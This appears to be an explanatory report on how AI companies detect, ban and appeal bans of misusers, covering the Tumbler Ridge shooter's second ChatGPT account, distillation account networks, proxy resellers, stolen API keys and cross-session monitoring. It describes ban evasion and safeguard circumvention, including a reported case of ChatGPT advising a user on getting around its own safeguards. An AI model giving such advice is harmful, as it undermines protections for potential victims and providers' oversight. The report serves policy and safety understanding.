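# Account bans and usage-policy enforcement against persistent misusers of AI models

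## How AI companies detect and ban misusers

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their most capable models on computers they control. Users send requests (prompts) to these computers through an app or other software and receive answers back. Each company publishes a usage policy, which sets rules on who may use its models and for what. If the company concludes that someone has broken the rules, it can ban the account, ending its access to the models. In February 2024, OpenAI began reporting publicly on the people and groups it bans, and Anthropic now does the same. Most of what outsiders know about these bans comes from the companies themselves.

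AI companies can detect and ban misusers because they host their models. Prompts and answers pass through the provider's machines, so the provider can examine them, compare them with the account's earlier activity, and disable the account. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, cannot monitor private use or cut it off.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a refused user can still rephrase the request or try again later. A ban removes the user, or at least the account, and it can be based on evidence that no single message contains. A mistaken ban is more harmful than a mistaken refusal because the user loses the whole service rather than one answer.

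### Bans among the other safeguards

Published lists of AI safeguards give bans surprisingly little room. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading developers, there are five families of protective measure:

- limiting what a model knows
- training it to behave well
- detecting bad use and intervening
- controlling who has access
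- helping governments and other outsiders defend themselves

Measures against accounts fall under the last three families. The Forum lists ending a user's session under detection and intervention, along with blocking an answer, sending a case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police. Access control includes checking who users are and making it hard for one person to hold many accounts. The last family includes sharing information about threats.

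AI providers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the bloc's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies only to makers of the most advanced models; its chairs had roughly five to fifteen companies in mind. Measure 5.1 lists eight examples of safety mitigations, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users, but not account bans. The closest provision is Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, which suggests, among other methods, collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow.

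The list only gives examples, so a company could still count bans towards its obligations. However, mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", a standard that fits bans poorly because a determined person may get round one by opening another account. Both documents most likely say little about bans because they focus on the model and the system around it, whereas a ban applies to a person.

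### From flag to appeal

A case can start in three ways, probably most often with an automated flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's tools: classifiers (automated systems that flag or block content likely to break the rules), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several specially prompted or trained copies can run alongside a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm.

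Both companies also take reports of misuse from users, and Anthropic hears from intelligence partners as well. It is unclear how well user reporting works. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's system in September 2025 for *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Its researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old to file 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers, and got one reply in two weeks. This is only weak evidence about tips that lead to bans, because the reports concerned the chatbot's output rather than another user's conduct, and OpenAI may have read them without replying.

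Finally, staff investigators search for misuse themselves, and they can trace it well beyond the account where they began. The investigation behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) started with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community based in Israel, with a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia, which people in Russia were promoting while disguising their origins.

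Flags need checking because harmful users are rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 users in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in a thousand. Reviewers then receive about 1,090 cases, of which 90 are real. Requiring stronger evidence for a flag reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but it also misses more dangerous users.

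At OpenAI, trained staff then read the flagged material in context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes how reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. The Frontier Model Forum rates human judgement highly for ambiguous cases but concedes that human review is slow, hard to scale and intrusive, since a stranger reads someone's conversations.

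AI companies penalize misuse in steps. According to OpenAI's 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires online services to publish data on their moderation, an automated system records each account's violations and sends warnings that termination may follow. Repeat offenders can lose access to one service or their entire account. OpenAI terminates accounts immediately for the gravest violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also responds to violations with warnings, suspensions or terminations.

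Banning one account does little if the same person has others, so OpenAI says it may also ban a user's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts and blocked new registrations to stop scammers in Poipet, Cambodia. Users can get around these measures through ban evasion, which means regaining access after a ban, usually through a new account or someone else's. Unless a provider demands identity verification (proof of who a user is), it has to infer which accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI, for example, failed to detect the second ChatGPT account of the person who carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

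Most cases stay between the company and the user, but OpenAI notifies the police (a "law-enforcement referral") when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It deliberately keeps the criteria loose because a user planning violence may never state the target, means and timing in a chat.

Companies also share what they learn. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* overview describes a six-step process in which the team detects misuse, investigates it, attributes it to someone where the evidence allows, bans the account, feeds its findings into classifiers and policies, and shares them with governments, partners and the public where relevant. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's technical report describes voluntary sharing in terms of threat models and risk assessments, not a common list of banned users, so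 a company may well not know that another has banned someone.

The last step is the appeal, which OpenAI users can make by email or through customer support. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of the reasons for its decision, so an explanation is not guaranteed. The company said in its 2024 report that a human agent reviews appeals against terminated accounts.

### How many bans, and how many mistakes

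The two companies count different things. OpenAI's headline figure counts networks, which are groups of accounts it attributes to a single operation. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2024) reported more than 20 since the start of the year. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) reported over 40 since February 2024. OpenAI has since added more cases, including two influence operations with Russian and Iranian links in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026). A network may contain a handful of accounts or many, so the total mostly measures how much investigating and publishing OpenAI has done.

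Anthropic counts accounts, and its numbers are much larger. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts on its Transparency Hub for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
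| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and Anthropic gives no breakdown that would explain the increase. The total of 11.4 million includes bans for breaching the usage policy, the terms of service, and the supported regions policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude, so it does not measure how many people tried to use Claude for crime. The total averages about 63,000 bans a day, so it is unlikely that a person assessed each one in the way OpenAI describes for threats of violence.

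OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives half-yearly numbers for government data requests and child-safety reports but no comparable total of banned accounts. The reports that both companies file under the Digital Services Act don't provide full totals either, because they cover only users in the EU and only some features. Anthropic's latest report covers May to December 2025. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company includes warnings to users under "suspension" of service and counts each penalty separately when one piece of content draws several, so adding up its figures could overstate the number of bans.

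Reversals on appeal are the best public evidence on wrongful bans, but they are hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, granting more than one appeal in ten, about three times the earlier rate. Its detection may have become less accurate as it scaled up, or its reviewers may have become more lenient or been clearing a backlog from the previous year. The published numbers are consistent with all of these explanations.

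They also do not show how many bans were wrongful. Applying the 10.6% rate to every ban would give about 1.2 million mistakes in six months, which is almost certainly too high, because people with a real grievance are more likely to appeal than someone running a batch of throwaway accounts. Taking the 42,000 as the full count would be too low, because more than 96% of bans drew no appeal, and some of those users will have been innocent people who switched to a competitor instead. A rejected appeal also does not prove that the ban was right, as the company is judging its own decision.

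For a rough comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own channels under the Digital Services Act. Most of those platforms are not AI services, and the decisions include deleting and hiding posts as well as suspending accounts. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is harder to persuade on appeal.

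### The 832-account study

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic staff, is the most detailed study of banned users so far. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. They are a subset of the cyber bans in that period, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about what each user had done to map it onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The mapping produced 13,873 observations.

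Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added the components because multiplying them, the usual method in security, makes the whole score zero if any component is zero. Someone who built working malware with no known victim would then be scored as no risk. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

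The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The authors interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, and they cite a shift towards work inside networks already breached. They acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise, but it could account for a lot. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones, the share would have risen by the same amount without any change among attackers. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so changes to those classifiers can affect both which accounts enter the sample and how they score. Anthropic has since adjusted its detection towards the techniques associated with high scores, so a repeat of the study would probably find more high-risk accounts even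 if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may be true, but their evidence is the rising share, and a share within a selected sample doesn't show whether the total number is growing.

Every count of banned users depends on both how many people misuse a model and what fraction of them the provider catches, and the count alone doesn't reveal either. A thousand bans could cover nearly all the misusers or one in a hundred. To estimate the fraction caught, a provider could have staff review a random sample of unflagged accounts. It could also check outside tips against its own records. If tipsters name 100 accounts that turn out to be breaking the rules, and the provider's systems had already caught 60, then those systems catch about 60% of the kind of misuse that outsiders notice. Neither company's transparency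 page includes such an estimate.

The harm that bans prevent is even harder to measure. A banned user may give up, return under another name or switch to a different model, and the provider often cannot tell which. Some users have already got what they wanted by the time they are banned, since the malware requests in the 832-account study all date from before the bans. No responsible company would run a clean test, because it would mean leaving some dangerous users unbanned to see what they did.

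## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account

Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, had been describing gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI banned her account in June 2025, and she opened another. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had not told the police about her, and it now faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting.

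### From the flag to the shooting

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), described how the company handled the account. An automated system detected it, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the user to law enforcement. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account. It did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold at the time. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated a referral before company leaders decided against it, as the Wall Street Journal first reported and OpenAI later confirmed.

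Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Around two dozen others were injured, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

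### A looser threshold

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria, which it still uses, so that it could refer a user who never spells out a plan in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if the company discovered it today.

The timing of this change is awkward for the company. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had refined the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which almost certainly means before the shooting, only 16 days earlier. OpenAI may therefore have had a rule that would have sent the case to the police while Van Rootselaar was still alive, but did not apply it to accounts it had already banned. This isn't certain, because the letter also credits "continued learnings", and some of the loosening may have come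 after the attack. Even so, rereading old bans for violence whenever the threshold changes would be a fairly cheap precaution, and it is not among the letter's promises. O'Leary committed OpenAI to:

- strengthening its detection of returning violators, with priority for those who pose the highest risk
- periodically reassessing the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence
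- setting up direct contacts with Canadian police
- pointing users in distress to help in their own country or region
- working with the Canadian government on the referral criteria and on transparency about reports to the police

Two months later, in an April statement about its safety work, OpenAI repeated the flexible criteria but gave no figures for referrals or for returning users it had caught, so the statement gives little sign of how well these measures worked. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that British Columbia accuses the company in a lawsuit of never delivering the promised reforms, an allegation the province has yet to prove.

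Also in April, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) opened a free account, pretended to plan a mass shooting and got extensive advice on weapons and tactics before ChatGPT refused to continue. This is evidence that the model's refusals were still unreliable. It does not show whether OpenAI had become better at recognising banned users who return, because the reporter had not been banned.

### How the second account escaped notice

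OpenAI already had a system for catching people who open new accounts after a ban. O'Leary wrote that it covers users banned under the violent activities policy, so it was meant to find users like Van Rootselaar.

The company found the second account once it knew her name, which suggests that something in the account's records pointed to her. That makes the failure look avoidable, although searching for one known person is much easier than comparing every new account with every banned one on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Accepting weak matches will lock out relatives, housemates and people with similar names, while requiring strong ones will let more banned users back in. A provider could accept weaker matches only for people it has banned over violence, since wrongly blocking a user does far less harm than readmitting a future attacker. O'Leary's promise to prioritise the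 riskiest offenders may mean something like this.

OpenAI could also have caught her through what she wrote on the new account. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report on an unsealed court filing by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, cites company figures that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek help. The plaintiffs allege that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to obtain violent material. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version, wrote that she would switch to other AI tools, and then cut her ChatGPT use by over 90%.

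The dispute over the autumn update concerns the months after the ban, and so presumably the second account. OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals in its defence, but they could also be evidence against it. If hundreds came from the second account, the company had plenty of signals that should have prompted another review, but it had far fewer if nearly all came before June 2025. The totals reported so far do not separate the two accounts, and a refusal by the model does not necessarily send a case to a reviewer.

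It is too early to judge what part the second account played in the killings. OpenAI refused to give the provincial government the chat history, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. It is also challenging the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Mother Jones published what it described as parts of the conversations, in which ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards and improving an ammunition device she had made. The magazine's September article did not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press noted in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), and its November article relied on unnamed ones.

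On 3 December, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release, from 8 December, of chat logs in the court documents, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She held back conversations containing tactical advice on weapons and explosives. Those conversations are probably the most important for deciding whether ChatGPT helped with the attack. Readers of the logs would also need to know which account each conversation came from, when it took place, and whether Van Rootselaar acted on the answers.

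### Who decided not to call the police

Both sides agree that OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned Van Rootselaar's first account, that it did not contact the police, and that she later opened a second account. They disagree about how the company decided not to contact the police. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the first account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

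The lawsuits filed in September also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled the reviewers, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it directly. To support its own claim that leaders overruled staff, British Columbia cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

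Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not Lehane, and that neither politics nor public relations played a part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether reviewers recommended a referral and someone more senior turned them down. That is plausible, since OpenAI has confirmed the internal debate. Leaders could have overruled staff in good faith because they read the threshold differently.

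### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April. According to Michigan Public (2026), they argued that the company was negligent in not reporting the chats and that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to challenge the shooter. They also accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school filed similar suits, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, as The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

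The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants damages to help pay for the recovery, including a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. By November there were 41 cases, including one from the local school district.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with very little compensation. On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases.

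The central legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted rather like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

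OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. This is a strong answer if the rule is read narrowly, but a less convincing reason to limit the duty to licensed psychotherapists. The better objection is that a therapist examines and gets to know a patient, whereas a provider usually has only text from a stranger, who may be writing fiction. In this case, though, trained staff had read the text and, according to the plaintiffs, believed the threat was real.

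A therapist's duty applies when a patient clearly threatens a specific target, according to IT之家. One complaint alleges that reviewers saw a threat to "real people", but even if the court accepts the comparison with therapists, the families may have to show that the chats made clear who those people were.

OpenAI also argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games. This argument seems to fit the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar much better than the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. A court could treat every answer as protected speech and still consider whether the company's employees should have made that call.

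Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI makes a similar no-duty argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and says it could not have known what the gunman planned. It is harder for OpenAI to say this about Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had reviewed the account. But if courts impose a duty only on companies that have read the threatening messages, they may give providers a reason to read fewer of them.

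### What a referral might have changed

The ban failed to protect even the provider's service, since Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT. A ban without a referral can protect other people when the user needs the model to do harm and has no good substitute, as might be true of a criminal who cannot write malware. But someone with access to guns can carry out a shooting without a chatbot, so a ban does much less to reduce the danger. A referral matters more in such cases because the police can intervene in ways that an AI company cannot.

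A referral to the police would not necessarily have prevented the attack. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented it, but the police would have had to identify a threat from chats that OpenAI did not consider proof of a plan, then take action that still made a difference eight months later. The call would have given them a chance to intervene, and its value depends on what they already knew about the shooter and what powers they had.

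The main argument against a lower threshold for police referral is that it would send the police many harmless users. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts and that 10 belong to future attackers. With a high threshold, they refer 50 accounts and catch five attackers. With a lower one, they refer 1,000 and catch nine. The extra 950 referrals would catch four more attackers and expose 946 harmless people to police attention. Some would be writing fiction, and others would be in distress and might stop confiding in anyone.

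The direction of this effect is hard to dispute, but its size depends on how far the threshold falls. Van Rootselaar's account had stood out enough for staff to debate referring it. OpenAI does its most detailed risk assessment on only a limited subset of cases, and referring the borderline cases in that subset would add far fewer people than reporting everyone who describes a shooting. Without figures on how many cases reach that stage and how many turn out to be dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's new threshold is too low or too high.

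### Canada's proposed law

Canada has not yet passed a law on when chatbot companies must report users to the police. On 10 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would cover AI chatbots as well as social media (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). On 5 December, the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which expected to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

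As introduced, the bill would require companies to publish a safety plan describing any procedures they have for alerting the police to serious risks, along with data on how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. It would not require them to alert the police, and a company without such procedures would apparently not have to create them. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

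Others worry that the bill goes too far. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that companies will treat the disclosure rule as encouragement to report sensitive chats, giving the police private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. By contrast, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Outsiders could examine published referral counts, but they would also need to know what the police found when following up.

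## Fake-account networks, resellers and stolen keys

Jesse Van Rootselaar got around her ban by opening another account. Some organisations hold thousands of accounts at a time, under false names or through middlemen, so that they can keep working when a provider bans some of the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides much of the public evidence on these organisations. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

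### A research platform that returned within days

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a life sciences grant application. The research was dual-use, meaning its results could help treat disease or cause harm. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of scientists, some with military links, access to Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries, so the platform disguised where the requests came from.

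The platform also used a service with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot go back and read earlier ones. The platform's developers did their own work through other accounts without this protection, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about them.

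Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays that hid the users' locations, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still had access to Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

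The scientists may never have lost access. They were using Claude through other companies, and Anthropic presumably could not cut off those companies without also cutting off their legitimate customers.

### Alibaba's second pool of accounts

Organisations that want a model's answers in bulk need far more accounts. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one, and AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Illicit distillation is the covert, large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a rival model without permission.

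Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company's first disclosure, accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

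All three companies appear again in the September report. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, but counted more than 12.1 million over 14 days in July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the February bans didn't stop DeepSeek.

The largest campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. They used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

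Anthropic's earlier count was much lower. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that the company's letter to US lawmakers described 28.8 million exchanges from over 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are complete, the operators made at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

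OpenAI faced a similar campaign that summer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes how operators got its models to reveal their hidden reasoning, the internal record a model produces as it works through a task. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it fully disrupted the campaign.

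OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its controls on new ones and fixed the bug the operators had exploited. The fix may well have mattered more than the bans, because it also works against accounts OpenAI has not found and accounts not yet opened.

### What a ban costs the evader

A ban forces the evader to pay for a replacement account, but that cost can be spread over all the exchanges the account produces before the next ban. At Alibaba's peak, accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day (3 million exchanges divided by 3,500 accounts). The table shows how much replacement would add to the evader's costs, excluding usage charges, at assumed prices of $20 for an ordinary account and $200 for one that is harder to obtain.

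| Assumed price per account | Time before each ban | Added cost per exchange | Added cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 day | 2.3 cents | $70,000 |
| $20 | 10 days | 0.23 cents | $7,000 |
| $200 | 1 day | 23 cents | $700,000 |
| $200 | 10 days | 2.3 cents | $70,000 |

At $20 an account, banning accounts after one day would have added about $3.5 million to the cost of all 151 million exchanges, and banning them after ten days would have added about $350,000. Neither sum would deter a company of Alibaba's size. Replacing banned accounts becomes a serious expense only if a provider finds accounts within hours or makes new ones much harder to get.

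Using an account heavily spreads the cost of replacing it over more exchanges, but also makes it easier to spot. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's case averaged only two suspicious prompts a day each. If each account cost $20 and was banned after one day, replacing it would add $10 to the cost of each prompt. The operators probably paid much less, since some accounts may have been free and they may have used each account for other prompts that OpenAI did not count.

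Replacement accounts also make ban totals harder to interpret. An operator who replaces 20,000 banned accounts every day for a month adds 600,000 bans to the total. A few persistent networks could therefore account for much of the steep rise in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026.

### Proxy resellers

An organisation can leave replacing accounts to a proxy reseller, a service that sells unauthorised access to a model through accounts it controls. In a joint advisory on distillation, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), report that Chinese AI companies buy grey-market access through resellers called "transfer stations", share bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

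Because of resellers, a provider cannot assume that an account has only one user. Anthropic found an account that had carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning a reseller's accounts can therefore disrupt several misusers at once, but the reseller makes its money by selling access, so it has a strong incentive to replace them.

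The resellers' customers take risks too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly ran on a different model. It also stole its customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect customers' exchanges with American models as training data.

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied open-source software that turns the free access in AI apps into an interface for other programs. They found 513 such projects and traced 1,588 routes from them to 64 AI services. On 304 routes (19.1%), the software could select or rotate between accounts, which lets someone with several accounts exceed the free allowance of one. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese services, were among the most common sources of free access.

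Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could obtain, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices studied. Providers evidently struggle to enforce these rules. The study cannot show how many banned users return this way, because it counts software rather than people and excludes routes that rely only on paid subscriptions or developer access. Hou and colleagues also found that 93% of the projects dated from 2026, which suggests rapid growth but may overstate it if older projects have disappeared.

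### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret string that lets software use a model and bills the use to the key's owner. Someone with a stolen key does not need their own account, and the provider's records attribute their use to the owner.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, ran a month-long campaign with Claude using only keys that their owners had left exposed. The hacker rotated between the keys, so the malicious requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations, and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14 of them. In a separate case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks.

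Banning the account behind a stolen key punishes the victim. Cancelling the key is better, but it can still break the owner's software until the owner installs a new key, and a thief with a stock of keys switches to another. The provider can look for sudden changes in a key's usage, which should work best when the thief's requests are numerous or very different from the owner's.

Customers can do more than the provider to prevent these thefts. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never broke into its own. It urges organisations to guard AI keys as carefully as the other credentials their live systems depend on.

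### Banning an organisation instead of an account

Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. For the February cases, it compared IP addresses, technical details of requests and evidence from other companies that had seen the same operators. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated patterns.

Linking accounts by shared behaviour is much more efficient than judging each account alone, because a network can change its names more easily than its working habits. However, resellers weaken this method by putting unrelated customers behind the same accounts and connections. A provider that bans everything associated with a reseller may also cut off people who did not know their access was unauthorised.

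Attribution also doesn't stop an organisation from opening more accounts. Anthropic knew that it was dealing with Alibaba and still had to find the second pool of accounts. Attribution is more useful to governments, which can impose penalties that an AI company cannot, but they and the public need evidence. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the summer campaign to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, as Johnson noted.

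### Identity verification

When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. In the cost example, a check that raises the price of an account from $20 to $200 increases the cost per exchange as much as banning accounts ten times sooner. It would also make it harder for a banned individual to return if they could otherwise open a second account for free.

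Determined criminals can sometimes pass identity checks. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report had automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces and was stockpiling them. Identity checks also do little to stop the use of stolen keys, because the keys were stolen from real customers who would pass.

Identity verification considerably reduces users' privacy because it links their legal names to conversations that may cover their health, finances or politics, and a leak could expose both. Some people have no suitable documents, and others, such as dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users, but travellers and people who use privacy services may look suspicious for innocent reasons.

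### Monitoring across a user's sessions

Providers can also look for misuse in a user's whole history instead of in single messages. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this against attackers who split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts from all sessions, and a language model then classifies the user as harmful or benign.

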